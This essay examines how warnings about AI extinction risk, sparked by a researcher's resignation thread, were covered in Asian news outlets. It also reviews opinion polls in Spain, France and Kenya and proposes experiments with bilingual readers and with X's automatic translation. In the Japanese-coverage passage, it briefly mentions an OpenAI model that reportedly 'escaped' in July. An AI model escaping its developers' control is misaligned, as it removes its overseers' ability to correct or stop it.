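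In Pew's survey, 53% of people in Japan had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 47% of Americans, according to New Space Economy. Yet Japanese respondents have been among the least nervous about AI in Ipsos's international polls. Pew didn't ask whether people had heard that AI might kill everyone, so these results don't show that ControlAI is wrong to hope people will become alarmed once someone tells them the facts.

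News coverage of the Coxon thread gave many Japanese people a chance to hear the warning about extinction. The broadcaster TBS reported on the thread two days later in *「AI開発競争で人類滅亡も」米アンソロピックの研究者が退職* (TBS NEWS DIG, 2026) and linked it to the OpenAI model that had escaped in July. The report also included a reply from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on a slower pace. The trade site Ledge.ai put Hubinger's 10% figure in the headline of *AnthropicのAI事前学習研究者が退職、「自己改善する超知能」競争を批判* (2026). The Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, also covered the thread in *「超知能」ＡＩが“人類滅亡招く”* (2026).

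In South Korea, 홍 (2026), in *AI가 10년내 인류 죽일 것” 앤트로픽 박차고 나온 27세 연구원*, connected Coxon with the "AlphaGo shock". In 2016, many Koreans watched Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a Korean champion and national hero, at the board game Go in Seoul. Seismic's researchers argue that people struggle to engage with AI takeover because nothing in their lives resembles it. The match gives Koreans a better reference point than most people have, but they are also the least worried in Pew's survey, so a reference point alone doesn't seem to produce worry. The match may even have made AI look like an industry that Korea had to master.

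Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. The table shows what happened to the "could" and the date in the coverage. It adds a Taiwanese article, 曾 (2026), *AI真的會「殺死人類」？*, and a Thai one, RYT9's *นักวิจัย Anthropic ลาออก เตือนการแข่งขันพัฒนา Superintelligence*, which relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

| Outlet or writer | Language | What readers saw, translated literally |
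|---|---|---|
| IT之家 | Chinese | AI could kill us all before the 2020s end |
| 曾 | Chinese (Taiwan) | may threaten human survival before 2030 |
| TBS NEWS DIG | Japanese | AI could destroy humanity by the end of the 2020s |
| Shimbun Akahata | Japanese | superintelligence will bring human extinction by the end of the 2020s |
| 홍 (headline) | Korean | AI will kill humanity within ten years |
| RYT9 (headline) | Thai | risks wiping out humanity this decade |

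Two of the six articles dropped the "could". The Japanese language can't explain this, because TBS kept the hedge in the same week that Shimbun Akahata dropped it. Korean can express the hedge too, and a summary attached to the Korean article mentions a "possibility" of extinction within ten years, but the headline writer left it out. Six articles are far too few to compare languages, but they suggest that a reader's choice of news outlet can matter more than their native language.

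These articles are also evidence only of what journalists wrote, and the public may have been indifferent. To measure a change in public opinion, a pollster would have had to ask Japanese or Korean readers the same question before and after 8 September, and none appears to have done so.

### French and Spanish speakers

Campaigners in France and Spain face different audiences from those in London. In YouGov's poll, 37% of Spaniards had a positive attitude to AI and 21% a negative one, while only a quarter of people in Britain and the United States were positive. Almost half of Spaniards expected more benefits than drawbacks. The French are less enthusiastic than the Spanish. Social Europe reports that between 41% and 45% of people in France, Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits.

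Both countries have local PauseAI groups. National chapters share a charter, so they mainly demand the same pause that PauseAI asks for in English. It is harder to establish how they open conversations, and no one has published a test of which opening works better in French or Spanish.

The polls give some reason to think that the best opening message would differ between countries. Job losses did well in Seismic's American message test. But when YouGov asked what AI had done to job security so far, the share who saw benefit minus the share who saw harm was −56 in Britain and +10 in Spain, so a Spanish campaigner who opens with jobs may puzzle people. The campaigner could still talk about future job losses, since in all nine countries the most common expectation was that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates. Artists are also likely to be harder to recruit in Spain, where people on balance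 thought AI had been good for creative culture (+30), than in Britain, where they thought it had been bad (−25).

Undecided people could be an opportunity for campaigns if they are new to the subject. At Nate Soares's Harvard talk, the people who had heard least about it changed their minds most. But a French person who answers "neither positive nor negative" may have already thought about AI at length and decided that it has both good and bad effects.

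### A Kenyan creator's audience

There is even less evidence for lower-income countries. In Pew's survey, only 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI. A national figure for "concern" in such a country combines people who follow the subject with many who barely know it but give an opinion anyway. Public First's 15 countries include Nigeria and South Africa, but the figure of just over a third combines respondents from all 15.

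Janet Oganah, a TikTok creator who covers AI and jobs, was born in Kenya and has lived most of her adult life in London. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people elsewhere may be starting to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way".

Time magazine reported in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and abuse, so that the company could make ChatGPT safer. To someone in Nairobi, "AI and jobs" may therefore mean badly paid work that AI companies have created, while an office worker in Ohio thinks of work those companies might take away. A warning that starts with jobs would need to continue differently in each place.

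Oganah's account helps show whom she reaches, but it isn't evidence that messages about jobs work better with East Africans than messages about extinction, because her followers chose a channel about jobs. Her audience also lives in several countries on three continents, with different incomes and governments, so national polls would be a poor guide to its views even if they were better.

### How to separate language from country

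The cleanest method is an experiment with bilingual people. A researcher could recruit people in one country who read English and Spanish equally well, and randomly assign each person one of the languages. In each language, half would read a warning about extinction and half would read an article about AI that doesn't mention it. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average in income, politics and trust in government. If the warning raised belief in the risk more in English than in Spanish, the language of the text would be the cause.

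The political scientists Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits randomly assigned bilingual people in Estonia to answer a survey in Estonian or Russian. They reported in 2017 that those who answered in Estonian gave more support to policies with distant benefits. They argued that the future feels closer in Estonian because the language doesn't mark the future tense. One experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it would be worth testing whether the effect extends to warnings about AI, since they are also about the future.

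People respond less emotionally in a second language, which complicates comparisons between languages. Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that about a third of people would push a man off a bridge to save five others when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, compared with about a fifth in their own. A Spaniard might likewise find "Everyone dies" milder in English just because English is a second language. A researcher would need native speakers of both languages, so that each text is in the first language of half its readers.

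The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose the warning raises ratings on a five-point scale by 0.25 in English, about what Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines, and by 0.10 in Spanish. If individual answers typically vary by about a point, the experiment would need roughly 1,400 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. That is about 5,600 bilinguals in total, more people than took part in any of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. Even then, people who read only Spanish might react differently, because bilinguals are unusual.

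A cheaper option is to compare language groups inside one country. Canadians answer polls in English or French, and Switzerland has German, French and Italian speakers under one government. This removes differences in national law and much of the difference in wealth. It doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because French-speaking Canadians also watch different television and vote for different parties, but a campaigner deciding how to approach Quebec may not need to know which of these factors matters.

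#### X's translation as an experiment

The other idea is to compare people before and after X launched automatic translation. So far this is only a proposal. *Does Automatic Translation Reshape Political Attitudes?*, a draft from April 2026, sets out how it might work for American politics and has no results yet. It has two parts:

1. Researchers create accounts in Korean, Japanese, Portuguese, Arabic and German that follow a few non-political accounts, and record what X shows them for four weeks before and four weeks after the worldwide launch. They then check whether the translated posts lean to the right.
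2. They show 800 to 1,000 Korean adults a simulated feed of eight posts. Some people see translated posts in favour of Donald Trump and others see neutral news, and the label that marks a post as a translation is either prominent or easy to miss.

The first part requires accounts set up to watch the four weeks before the launch of 7 April, but the draft describes that launch as already past, so it is too late to set them up. The proposal also relies on X having introduced translation between English and Japanese before other languages, but it did so less than two weeks earlier. By the time Coxon posted his thread in September, everyone had the feature, so no language without it was left for comparison. People who have switched translation off are a poor comparison group, because they probably differ from those who left it on.

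Researchers could quite easily adapt the second part to messages about extinction risk. They could show Koreans either translations of Coxon's posts, with or without a clear translation label, or unrelated posts. The draft predicts that people discount a message when they notice that a machine translated it. If that holds for warnings about AI, PauseAI might do better to have a Korean volunteer write the post. X could run the best version of the experiment by withholding the translation of some posts from randomly chosen users and then surveying everyone.
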